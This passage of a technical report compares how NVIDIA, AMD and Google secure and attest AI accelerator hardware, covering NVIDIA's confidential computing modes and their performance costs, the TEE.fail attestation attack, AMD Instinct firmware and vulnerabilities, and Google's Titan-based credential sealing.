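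NVIDIA says in its description of the Rubin platform that the newest NVLink switches perform parts of the all-reduce themselves, which can cut that operation's traffic by up to half. A switch has to read gradients to add them together, so an operator who uses this feature has to trust the switch as much as the GPUs.

### Protected PCIe on Hopper

NVIDIA first protected several GPUs together with Protected PCIe, for HGX boards with H100 or H200 GPUs. Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches to a single confidential virtual machine. Data moving between the CPU and the GPUs passes through bounce buffers, areas of ordinary memory that hold only encrypted data. Traffic between GPUs over NVLink is unencrypted. NVIDIA says in its announcement that it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

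The NVSwitches and the baseboard wiring must therefore be trusted. An intruder who controls the host software should still be unable to read the model weights, but someone who could tap the NVLink connections would see them unencrypted. NVIDIA partly compensates by extending attestation to the switches, so the verifier also checks that each switch is running in Protected PCIe mode.

At launch, the mode required HGX firmware 1.7.0, NVIDIA's r570 driver and an AMD Milan or Genoa CPU or an Intel Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids CPU. By August 2025, NVIDIA had raised the minimum firmware to 1.8.0 in its release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). According to the notes, the mode supports only air-cooled eight-GPU systems and only NVIDIA's own communication library, NCCL.

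According to the notes, Protected PCIe also cannot replace its encryption keys while a virtual machine is running, which matters for long training runs. Somebody with administrator access to the host could record a growing amount of data encrypted under one key and try to break the encryption. Each transfer also uses up a counter value, and the application crashes when the values run out. The only remedy is to shut down the virtual machine and start a new one. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in a white paper published the same month that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically, but this evidently did not yet apply to Protected PCIe.

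### Multi-GPU mode on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption*. Up to eight GPUs can join one confidential virtual machine, with both PCIe and NVLink traffic encrypted. Someone eavesdropping on the board's NVLink wiring should learn little more than the traffic's timing and volume.

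It is less clear how much an operator still has to trust the switches. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the NVLink path as encrypted but don't say whether an NVSwitch ever decrypts the data in transit. If only the GPUs hold the keys, a malicious switch could delay or drop traffic but not read it.

Support for multi-GPU confidential virtual machines on Blackwell reached customers well after the GPUs did. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still listed a temporary limit of one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* listed the HGX B200 and B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

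*Supported Platforms*, which covers NVIDIA's design for running containers inside confidential virtual machines, lists the same AMD and Intel CPU families as for Hopper. The design requires the operator to switch every GPU in a server to confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. A training company would probably do this anyway, but a cloud provider could not rent out half of such a server.

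### Rack-scale protection on Vera Rubin

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and 36 NVLink switch chips, at the CES trade show in January 2026. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus across the CPUs, the GPUs and the whole NVLink fabric, and that it is the first platform to offer confidential computing for a complete rack. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative credits this to the Vera CPU, which has its own confidential computing.

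Because NVIDIA also makes Vera Rubin's CPU, customers no longer need a processor from AMD or Intel, and no second company vouches for part of the system. On an HGX server, an attacker who stole NVIDIA's certificate keys would still need to fake the CPU's report. On Vera Rubin, those keys might be enough to fake the reports from every part of the rack, depending on how NVIDIA has separated its certificate authorities.

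Vera Rubin has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* dates the first shipments to August 2026. Customers may not be able to use the rack-scale protection yet, since Blackwell GPUs were on sale before their multi-GPU mode worked. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Rubin as a supported platform and refers readers to a separate list, *Supported Platforms*, for details, but a version of that list on NVIDIA's GitHub site includes nothing newer than Blackwell.

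| | Protected PCIe (Hopper) | Multi-GPU mode (Blackwell) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected system | 8 GPUs, 4 NVSwitches | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs |
| CPU–GPU traffic | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU–GPU traffic over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Hardware to trust | CPU, GPUs, NVSwitches, NVLink wiring | CPU, GPUs, possibly NVSwitches | CPUs, GPUs, any switch that adds up data |
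| CPU | AMD Milan or Genoa; Intel Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids | Same families | NVIDIA Vera |
| Firmware | HGX 1.8.0 or later | 1.2.0 or later for one GPU; NVIDIA tested the B300 with 1.4 | No minimum in NVIDIA's list |
| Status | Generally available | Available | Hardware shipping; support for the confidential mode unclear |

In all three designs, the customer also has to trust the software inside the virtual machine.

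### Combining the reports

On an eight-GPU Hopper server, a full check involves thirteen reports: one from the CPU, eight from the GPUs and four from the switches. The exact order of the steps depends on the software.

1. The customer's verifier sends a nonce to the confidential virtual machine.
2. The CPU signs a report with a measurement of the virtual machine as it was at launch. Intel's and AMD's formats both include a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill, usually with the nonce or a hash of it.
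3. The GPU driver opens an SPDM session with each GPU. The two sides use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them agree on a secret key over a line that others can read.
4. Software in the virtual machine collects a signed report from each GPU and switch.
5. The verifier checks the CPU's report against Intel's or AMD's certificates and the other reports against NVIDIA's, and compares all the measurements with reference values. Customers can do this themselves or use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which accepts the GPU and CPU evidence as one bundle.
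6. If everything passes, the software marks the GPUs as ready, and the customer can send in secrets such as the key that decrypts the model.

An operator who checks only the ready mark would not notice that a GPU is in NVIDIA's developer mode, which keeps encryption on but allows performance measurements that could leak information. A GPU that starts in this mode is already marked as ready, but it fails attestation.

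NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to later work. Attesting once suits a short inference job better than a months-long training run. In its release notes, NVIDIA recommends attesting regularly.

### What ties the reports to one machine

If Q is the CPU's report, G_1 to G_8 the GPUs' reports, S_1 to S_4 the switches' reports and N the nonce, the simplest verifier accepts the server when

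V(Q, N) and V(G_1, N) and … and V(G_8, N) and V(S_1, N) and … and V(S_4, N)

all hold, where V stands for the checks on one report. As in the relay attack on a switch tray, every one of these can hold even if the reports come from different machines.

The encrypted sessions supply part of the missing link. During the key exchange a GPU normally proves its identity with a signature, so the virtual machine knows which GPU holds the other end of the session. The virtual machine could pass this on by putting a hash of the device keys into the free field of the CPU's report:

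h = H(N ‖ K_1 ‖ K_2 ‖ … ‖ K_12),

where K_1 to K_12 are the public keys of the eight GPUs and four switches. The CPU would then vouch for the virtual machine's software, and that software would vouch for the devices it is connected to. The verifier would reject any report signed with a key outside the list. This works only if the CPU's report is itself genuine and the measured software fills in the field honestly.

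NVIDIA's GPU reports do not contain such a link on their own. According to the press article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, they are not bound to the virtual machine that uses the GPU. The article is a secondary source, but NVIDIA's engineers also treat the general problem as unsolved. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk at a confidential computing conference, Nertney and Gilson (2026) list binding separate components into trusted subsystems, to prevent relay and substitution attacks, as an open challenge. They also mention inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

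How much a substitution helps an attacker depends on what they replace. If the host secretly connects a genuine virtual machine to a genuine GPU in another building, the session is still encrypted all the way to that GPU, so the host learns little. However, the attacker may be able to work on that GPU undisturbed, and on Hopper they could read its NVLink traffic by probing the board. If the attacker can replace the virtual machine, no protection is left, because the customer would send the decryption key straight to the attacker's software.

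On Hopper, attestation gives weaker assurance about the switches than about the GPUs. A switch's report can show that a genuine NVSwitch is attached to the virtual machine over PCIe, but not that the GPUs' NVLink wires lead to that switch. The wires do lead there on an undamaged baseboard, because NVIDIA builds the board as one unit.

A rack adds the problem of numbers. Seventy-two GPUs, 36 CPUs and 36 switch chips make 144 reports before anyone counts network adapters. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmless mismatch, such as a half-finished firmware copy, the chance of at least one in the rack would be

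1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴ ≈ 13%.

The set of parts can also change during a job. NVIDIA advertises switch trays that technicians can swap while the rack is running, traffic that reroutes around a failed switch, and in-service software updates. These features are useful for long training runs, but each can make the list of attested parts out of date. A verifier would need a rule for admitting a new switch without stopping the job, or the operator would have to give up some of these features.

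### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the CPU half of this arrangement. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area in which a confidential virtual machine runs. The researchers placed a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory to record the encrypted traffic. The memory encryption turns repeated values into repeated patterns, which let them recover attestation keys. They estimated that the equipment cost under $1,000.

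Someone with such a key can sign a CPU report for a virtual machine that has no protection. If they pair it with a genuine report from a GPU they control, the customer's check succeeds, even if the GPU has no flaw. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack "also breaks GPU attestation" because NVIDIA's design uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. They demonstrated GPU workloads that ran outside the protected environment and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

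Putting the device keys into the CPU's report would not stop this, since the attacker could use the stolen key to sign any list of keys. The stolen key could come from any genuine processor, not just one in the customer's own server, unless the verifier knows which processors to expect. If an operator kept a register of its CPUs, like the register of switch-tray keys, and kept those machines in locked rooms, the thief would have to attack one of them. A company that trains in its own data centre can do this fairly easily, but a customer who rents capacity depends on the provider for both the register and the locked rooms.

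| Company | Position on the attack |
|---|---|
| Intel | Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the technique extends to 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors and keeps this type of physical attack out of scope |
| AMD | AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, since physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP |
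| NVIDIA | Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing two months before the paper, exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but include basic ones |

NVIDIA's position is difficult to reconcile with the other two. Nertney and Mandakolathur give protection against interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory as an example of what confidential mode should achieve. The researchers used an interposer on the CPU's DDR memory, an attack that the CPU makers do not promise to resist. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's goals would overestimate the protection of the whole server. Intel's list of affected processors includes both Intel families that NVIDIA supports for its multi-GPU modes.

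The published attack covers Intel and AMD processors. It is no evidence either way about NVIDIA's Vera CPU, which has a different memory system.

### The cost on Blackwell

The most detailed outside measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026), a paper from the company Confidential.ai. The paper compares runs with confidential computing on and off, using the same disks, models and GPUs, on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. The "on" runs combined NVIDIA's confidential mode with an Intel TDX virtual machine. The tests cover both inference and training, but mostly inference.

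| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, at each of several load levels | 1 | Under 1% |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| Same model and answer length | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Same model, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time |
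| Same training, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time |
| Training, mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% more time |

(A token is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each token.)

Asad and Grunseid trace the costs to two sources. One is the exchange between the CPU and the GPU. Each time the CPU launches a program on the GPU, it pays a fixed delay, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. On one GPU a launch took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. The serving program vLLM makes about 185 launches for each step of text generation, so the predicted delay per step is

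185 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,270 microseconds,

against a measured 2,280. Software that bundles many launches into one removes most of this delay.

The 34 to 39% loss on a single GPU has a different cause. Serving software normally copies each step's new tokens back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. With confidential computing on, the GPU must wait for the copy to finish. The patched software moves the copy to a separate worker thread so the GPU can keep working during it. With launches bundled as well, the loss falls below 1%.

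The other source is NVLink encryption, which software cannot remove. Bandwidth for direct copies between GPUs fell by 11 to 18%, and a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The paper reports a 10% loss for an all-reduce, but its bandwidths of 185 and 156 gigabytes per second give a loss of about 16%.

In the 16-bit training runs, the dense model took 15.8 seconds with confidential computing and 13.95 without, presumably per step. The paper attributes the slowdown entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. That is plausible because matrix arithmetic ran at full speed, but the test switched all protections on or off together, so it couldn't isolate the effect of NVLink encryption. The summary figure of 10 to 13% leaves out the 8-bit run. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, whereas the main inference comparison had five runs on each side.

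The company's name suggests a commercial interest in reporting small losses, but NVIDIA's own test found similar results for inference. It ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on an HGX B300 and measured throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% across fourteen settings. NVIDIA summarises this as up to 98% of normal performance, but only two settings reached 98%, and the average loss was just under 4%.

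### Training runs larger than one server

Neither benchmark measured training across several servers, which is how companies train the largest models. The eight-GPU result does not necessarily apply there, because confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network adapter read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that data for another server has to go from the GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU and GPU, through the same encrypted bounce buffers as ordinary PCIe traffic.

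They measured about 10 gigabytes per second on that path for each GPU, and one processor core does nearly all of the encryption for a GPU, so adding cores doesn't help. The network adapters that NVIDIA pairs with its newer Blackwell systems carry 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second for each GPU. If a job spends a fraction f of each step on traffic between servers at full network speed, and this traffic becomes ten times slower, the step takes

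(1 − f) + 10f = 1 + 9f

times as long. With f at 5%, the step would take 45% longer. Real jobs overlap communication with computation and rarely fill the network, so the true cost could be much lower. The estimate still suggests that the network, and not NVLink, would be the main expense of confidential training on a large Blackwell cluster.

Starting the job would also be slower. In one test, the encrypted path from the CPU to a GPU ran at 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 would take 52 seconds instead of about four. The delay hardly matters once a day, but it could add up in a job that often saves and reloads the model. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting a confidential virtual machine takes.

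The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) should remove the detour by letting a PCIe device join the confidential virtual machine's protected environment and access its memory directly over an encrypted link. Fast transfers between servers cannot return until the CPU, the GPU and the network adapter all support TDISP, and Asad and Grunseid say this support was not yet shipping on their system.

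Vera Rubin moves the boundary from eight GPUs to 72, so more of the traffic stays on encrypted NVLink. A standard DGX SuperPOD has eight of these 72-GPU racks, or 576 GPUs, and traffic from a large run still has to cross the network between them. NVIDIA says the rack's ConnectX-9 adapters can encrypt traffic between GPUs and attest to their own state. Nertney and Gilson's talk also covered a way to run confidential computing across several nodes. An operator would then have to attest the network adapters as well, and decide which racks may share keys.

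## AMD Instinct accelerators: what is documented and what is not

AMD's Instinct accelerators do the same work as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The main public evidence on how Instinct accelerators check their firmware is AMD's release notes and security bulletins, which often name security components without explaining them. The MI300X, the eight-accelerator product in the MI300 series, is the best documented.

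### The MI300X board

The MI300X baseboard, which AMD calls the UBB, holds eight accelerator modules built to the open OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) design. AMD's event logs number them OAM_0 to OAM_7. In its tuning guide, AMD shows every accelerator one hop from every other over Infinity Fabric, its direct link between GPUs. This layout needs 28 connections (8 × 7 / 2) and no switch chips, so an operator has no counterpart to the NVSwitch to check. AMD does not say in the guide whether the accelerators encrypt this traffic.

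The Satellite Management Controller (SMC) manages the board, much as the HMC does on NVIDIA's boards. It runs OpenBMC, open-source firmware for management controllers, and accepts commands through Redfish. AMD's firmware notes from November (AMD, 2024) describe events that the SMC logs when an accelerator resets. A bug fix in the same notes shows that the SMC also writes new firmware for the accelerators during an update.

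AMD ships the board's firmware as one bundle. The table is based on the May 2026 release. AMD (2026) gives only names and version numbers for that release, so most of the roles are inferred from the names.

| Entry in the bundle | Probable role |
|---|---|
| ROT | Firmware of a root of trust |
| IFWI (Integrated Firmware Image) | Starts the accelerator |
| SMC | Runs the management controller |
| SMC FPGA, UBB FPGA | Configure logic for the controller and the baseboard |
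| Retimer (five versions) | Runs the PCIe retimers |
| Remote management | Lets the server manage an accelerator without its driver |
| VR | Sets up the voltage regulators |

### Firmware checks at start-up

Each accelerator contains an AMD Secure Processor (ASP), which is separate from the parts that do the arithmetic. AMD's EPYC server CPUs have a processor of the same name, which according to AMD manages cryptographic keys and handles secure boot and firmware verification. The ASP in an Instinct accelerator probably does the same. In its May 2026 security bulletin, AMD (2026) reports a flaw in an MI300X ASP command whose name includes LOAD_GFX_IP_FW. The ASP evidently helps to load firmware for the GPU's other engines, and would be the natural place to verify that firmware.

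Instinct may follow the usual secure boot pattern, but AMD's MI300X notes and bulletins do not give the signature algorithm, the location of the trusted key or the response to a failed check.

AMD fixed one ASP flaw through the firmware bundle and others through ROCm, its software platform for GPU computing. Some of the ASP's code is therefore probably stored in flash on the board, and the rest loaded from the server's disk, as NVIDIA's GSP-RM is.

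The ROT entry in the bundle is probably a separate security chip, similar to NVIDIA's ERoT. It has its own firmware version. AMD has fixed a timing fault that made the ROT report self-test errors to the SMC. AMD does not say how many of these chips a board has or which firmware they check.

AMD makes several builds of the ROT firmware. In one set of notes, AMD labels version 40730000 "Pre-Production", 20730000 "Production Debug" and 00730000 "Production". The May 2026 bundle for the MI300X lists 20790000 and 00790000. If the first digit still indicates the build type, AMD releases a debug build alongside the production build. AMD does not explain what the debug build permits, but an operator who found a version starting with 2 on a live server would have reason to ask about it.

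### Signing keys and old firmware

AMD releases the firmware and almost certainly signs it, though the evidence for signing is indirect. For the newer MI350X and MI355X, AMD lists a bundle entry called "apcfg_active" with fields for a signing key, a security version and a customer. The name may mean "application processor configuration", since makers of security chips often call the protected chip the "application processor".

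The signing key number is 20 in that bundle. It was 0 in an earlier AMD bundle whose numbering matches the same product line. AMD may have replaced a key between the two releases, or 0 may have stood for a test key. The customer number is 1 in both, so AMD may prepare different configurations for different buyers. Separate configurations would not give a buyer its own signing key, and AMD's notes include no way to install one.

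The evidence on anti-rollback is also incomplete. AMD added a warning for when the board blocks a downgrade of the firmware bundle, so at least one product has some protection. Either fuses or a rule in the SMC's software could enforce it, but only fuses would still work against an intruder who controlled the SMC.

On MI350 platforms, an administrator can also update the IFWI and the remote management firmware from the host with a command-line tool, according to a July 2026 guide (AMD, 2026). An intruder with administrator rights on the host could run the same tool, so the board itself would have to reject a malicious image.

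### No documented attestation report

It is unknown whether an Instinct accelerator can give a customer a signed report of its firmware. AMD's MI300X firmware notes, its tuning guide and its bulletins from 2025 and 2026 describe no attestation key, certificate chain or reference manifest. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a vendor would normally explain attestation in a separate document and might share it only with large customers.

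An operator can read firmware versions with AMD's tools and compare them with the release notes. The notes also give a hexadecimal number for each component, which encodes the version and is not a hash of the firmware. For IFWI 01.13.182096 the number is 0x10D2C750, in which 1, 0D and 2C750 are hexadecimal for 1, 13 and 182096. Comparing versions would reveal a missed update, but an intruder who had replaced the firmware could make it report any version.

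The SMC may report the result of a firmware check. In the November 2024 notes, two Redfish events include a field called "SecureFWVerifySuccess", but its values are the names of reset-related events, so the label may be an editing mistake. The notes also list an event called "BootSuccess secure". Any Redfish event reporting a successful check would be only as trustworthy as the SMC that sends it.

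AMD documents SPDM for the Alveo MA35D, but that card belongs to a different product family, so its documentation is not evidence about Instinct. According to Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation*, the card returns firmware hashes but does not support signatures or challenges.

An EPYC CPU can attest a confidential virtual machine through SEV-SNP, but the attestation report does not cover the firmware of an accelerator attached to that machine. A customer renting such a server would have signed evidence about the CPU side only, unless AMD offers separate attestation for the accelerator.

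AMD's performance tuning guide for the MI300X includes validated BIOS settings for servers with EPYC 9004 CPUs. These settings turn off Transparent Secure Memory Encryption, which encrypts all host memory and is separate from SEV-SNP. Without it, someone who tapped the memory bus could read model weights as they passed through the host, unless a confidential virtual machine protected them. The guide also recommends pass-through mode for the IOMMU, the hardware that can limit which memory a device can reach. In that mode, an accelerator that the host uses directly can normally reach most host memory, and so could malicious firmware on it.

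### The MI350 and MI400 series

The MI350 series uses the same kind of bundle as the MI300X, with entries for the ROT, the SMC and an IFWI for each model. The main security-related additions are the signing key and security version fields.

AMD planned the MI400 series for 2026, along with a rack-scale system called Helios. *AMD Delivers Up to Four Times the AI Performance* describes Helios as combining MI400 accelerators, AMD's "Venice" CPUs and its Pensando "Vulcano" network cards. AMI, a maker of server firmware, identifies the accelerator in AMD's rack design as the MI455X and offers its own software to manage the rack. Neither description covers secure boot or attestation. Since AMD makes the CPUs, accelerators and network cards, a customer would probably depend on AMD for all the main evidence about the rack, as they would on NVIDIA for Vera Rubin.

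The table lists the answers to the four questions for the MI300 and MI350 series. "Unknown" means that AMD's firmware notes, tuning guide and bulletins do not contain enough information to answer the question. All four answers are unknown for the MI400 series and Helios.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What does the platform measure? | AMD's tools show firmware versions | Documented |
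| | Hashes of firmware or settings | Unknown |
| Who signs the firmware? | AMD | Inferred |
| | Whether an owner can add a key | Unknown |
| Who certifies the device's identity? | No certificate authority named | Unknown |
| Who can verify the result? | The operator can compare version numbers | Documented |
| | Whether anyone can check a signed report | Unknown |

AMD's part in founding Caliptra does not change these answers, because it does not show that any Instinct product contains the design.

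### The February 2025 bulletins

Two AMD bulletins from February 2025 describe four flaws in the MI300X. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) covers three in the management controller (SMC), and its *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6008, February 2025* (2025) includes one in the security processor (ASP).

| Flaw | Part | Effect | Access needed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
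| CVE-2024-21927 | SMC | Special characters in Redfish commands crash management services | Low privileges, over the network | Medium |
| CVE-2024-21935 | SMC | Altered Redfish commands delete files from the root directory | Low privileges, over the network | Medium |
| CVE-2024-21936 | SMC | Repeated altered commands crash management services | Low privileges, over the network | High |
| CVE-2024-20508 | ASP | Writes outside the intended memory | Privileged attacker | Medium |

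The privilege levels for the SMC flaws come from vulnerability databases. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-21927* (2025) scores the first flaw 5.0 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-11120* (2025) gives the second the same score but claims that a remote attacker could run arbitrary commands. That claim looks mistaken, because Supermicro mentions only deleted files and the score is based on no loss of confidentiality. The third flaw has the largest effect on availability, and Cybersecurity Help's *#VU104140 Input validation error in AMD Instinct MI300X* (2025) lists no public exploit for it.

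As described, none of the SMC flaws exposes model weights. NVIDIA's comparable flaw in the HMC was worse because it could give an intruder administrator access to the controller. The ASP flaw matters more for weights because AMD lists loss of confidentiality among its possible effects. It is hard to exploit because the attacker cannot choose where the write lands, but the ASP is probably where the accelerator's own checks start.

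Version 24.12 of the GPU firmware bundle fixes all four vulnerabilities. AMD released its first 24.12 build in August 2024 and two more in September, but Supermicro was still testing the update on affected products in February 2025. An operator who waited for the server maker could have run vulnerable firmware for months after AMD had a fix. The bundle also requires ROCm 6.2 or later, so operators on earlier versions had to update the software that runs their training jobs.

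### Later bulletins

Since then, AMD has disclosed several flaws that are more directly relevant to the theft of model weights. The table lists the main ones for the MI300 series, from AMD's bulletins of August 2025 (AMD, 2025) and February and May 2026 (AMD, 2026).

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fix released | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36312 | From one virtual machine, read and write the memory of the host and other virtual machines | December 2024 | August 2025 |
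| CVE-2024-36323 | Read and write data that belongs to another virtual machine or process | December 2024 | May 2026 |
| CVE-2023-31323 | Corrupt memory through the ASP program for GPU links | August 2024 | February 2026 |
| CVE-2023-31324 | Change commands to that program while the ASP processes them | April 2025 | February 2026 |
| CVE-2024-21950 | Read a small area of the remote management firmware's memory | None planned | May 2026 |

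The first two vulnerabilities are the most serious for a company that rents accelerators, because another customer on the same hardware could exploit them with few privileges. Both arise in the part of the GPU that decodes JPEG images, which few training jobs need. A successful secure boot would not prevent either attack.

AMD released the fixes eight to eighteen months before it described the flaws. Operators who updated ROCm regularly were protected before attackers could read the bulletins, but those who kept one version for a long training run had no public warning that it was unsafe.

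AMD will not fix CVE-2024-21950 on the MI300A, MI300X, MI308X and MI325X because the flaw is in "immutable factory locked BL0 FW", probably the first boot loader of the remote management firmware. This is the clearest confirmation that part of the board starts from code nobody can change, which also means that flaws in that code cannot be patched. AMD says the remote management firmware holds no GPU data that an attacker could expose, and the flaw's severity score is only 1.8, but a similar flaw in the ASP's first code would be far more serious.

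The older MI210 and MI250 had a more serious ASP flaw, CVE-2023-31317, which scores 8.8. A local attacker with low privileges could read or write protected memory and perhaps run code, though AMD rates the attack as complex. AMD fixed the flaw in ROCm 7.0 in September 2025 and disclosed it in May 2026.

In September 2026, AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference* disclosed a flaw that lets a local user crash the server through the Linux driver. The flaw affects the MI300 series, the MI350X and the MI355X, and AMD lists a July 2026 driver update as the fix. It does not affect confidentiality.

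## Google's TPU servers: one company owns the chip, the board and the keys

NVIDIA and AMD sell accelerators to other companies, which then have to decide how far to trust the firmware. Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the servers and security chips around them, and it runs the data centres. Outside customers rent part of a TPU cluster. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) reports nearly 100 such customers, including frontier AI labs, so Google's servers hold other companies' model weights as well as its own.

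Google has published a good deal about how its servers check their firmware, but little of it is specific to TPUs.

### Titan outside the chip, another root of trust inside

Google's external root of trust is Titan, a low-power microcontroller whose first version dates from 2014. Google installs it in servers, network equipment and other data-centre devices. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) gives a machine-learning accelerator as an example of a processor that Titan might protect. Titan sits between the processor and the flash chip that holds its boot firmware, as the ERoT does on an HGX board.

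At power-on, Titan tests its own memory and then verifies firmware much as the ERoT does. It also checks every update. Google signs both Titan's firmware and the firmware that Titan checks.

Because an external chip depends on the wiring around it, Google also wants a root of trust inside each chip package. In its document on Titanium, its overall hardware security architecture, Google assigns this role to Caliptra. Caliptra sends signed measurements to Google's control plane, the systems that manage its machines. The measurements include the settings that open debug interfaces, which could otherwise give a technician deep access to a running chip.

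In Google's latest designs, one working Titan is enough to rebuild a machine. The main Titan holds backup firmware for critical devices and has separate wires to the other roots of trust, so Google can restore a machine even if an attacker has disabled its network and PCIe connections.

### Sealing a machine's credential

Each machine in Google's production network has a machine credential, Google's term for a key pair and a certificate from the company's internal certificate authority. Machines check one another's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a machine that cannot use its credential cannot join a cluster.

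Google Cloud (2024) describes how the company ties the credential to the software a machine boots. Google uses sealing, which encrypts a secret so that the security chip decrypts it only under a stated condition. A software update triggers the following steps.

1. Google's automation starts the update and tells the credential service which software versions the machine should run.
2. The credential service asks the machine's Titan for a sealing key. Titan ties the key to a policy and will use it only if the machine boots the intended software.
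3. The service compares that policy with the versions from step 1. If they agree, it issues a new machine credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key, and the machine keeps the encrypted copy on its disk.
5. At the next boot, each layer measures the one above it before handing over control. Titan measures the boot firmware, and the boot firmware measures the kernel or hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines).
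6. If the measurements satisfy the policy, Titan decrypts the credential and the operating system can use it.

Titan's own firmware version is also part of the condition. If m is the set of measurements from this boot, p the set in the policy, x the version of Titan's firmware and v the version that Google sealed the credential to, Titan can open the credential only when

m = p and x ≥ v.

If researchers find a flaw in kernel version A, Google distributes a fixed version B, issues new credentials that a machine can open only while running B, and revokes the old ones. A machine that still runs A, or that an intruder has rolled back to A, gets no jobs or user data until someone updates it. This lets Google retire a kernel across its fleet without burning a fuse in any machine.

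The condition x ≥ v deals with flaws in Titan's own firmware. Titan's hardware lets firmware version x derive keys for every version up to x, but no later ones. If version 6 has a flaw and version 7 fixes it, Google seals new credentials to version 7, and a Titan running version 6 cannot open them. A Titan running version 7 can still open secrets sealed to version 6, so an update does not lock a machine out of its stored data. Version 6 can also still open the old credentials, so Google has to revoke them.

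### Implicit attestation and signed reports

Google calls this process implicit attestation. A machine that can use its credential must have booted the intended software, so the machine at the other end of a connection only has to check a certificate, without a list of hashes or reference values.

An outsider can learn from the same certificate only that Google's certificate authority issued a credential, not which firmware the policy allowed. By contrast, an outsider who holds NVIDIA's root certificate can read the measurements in a signed report from one of NVIDIA's ERoTs and reject a release that NVIDIA still accepts. In Google's scheme, Google makes that judgement because it writes the policy.

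Implicit attestation also covers only the boot. Google says that a machine's credentials remain bound to its local Titan chip even if an attacker gains root access. That clearly protects the encrypted copy on the disk, but an intruder in the running operating system might still be able to use the decrypted credential until Google revokes it.

Google also acknowledges that someone with physical access to the board could insert a device into the connection between the CPU and Titan and try to capture the decrypted credential. When it described this weakness in May 2024, Google was still developing a fix that combines Caliptra with interfaces from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM standard.

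### Machines with several roots of trust

Google uses signed reports too, but it checks them itself. A single Google machine may have one root of trust for its CPU and another for a programmable network card. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) explains how the company attests all of them together. Google's engineers had presented such a framework earlier at a firmware conference. Andersen (2021) said there that its main goals were to recover from firmware flaws at scale and to reuse the same engineering across many kinds of hardware.

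Google's control plane writes and signs a policy for each machine. The policy lists every root of trust that should be present, with the certificate that authenticates it, its unique identity, its expected firmware and the measurements it should report. The steps below take place just before Google's job scheduler assigns work to the machine.

1. The scheduler fetches the policy from the machine, checks Google's signature and confirms that Google has not revoked the policy.
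2. It sends a nonce to each root of trust. The BMC or a similar controller passes on the requests and the signed replies, and has no other role in the check.
3. It compares each reply's signature, identity, nonce and measurements with the policy.
4. If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials for the job and then the user data.

Because the policy names individual devices, a compromised BMC cannot substitute a good report from another machine's chip. An owner of NVIDIA switch trays has to build its own list of keys to get the same protection.

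Google stores the policy on the machine under test so that the scheduler does not depend on a database that might be down. An intruder cannot alter the policy without breaking its signature, and Google can revoke any policy by its serial number. The scheduler also uses a local copy of the revocation list, so it might accept an outdated policy until a new list arrives.

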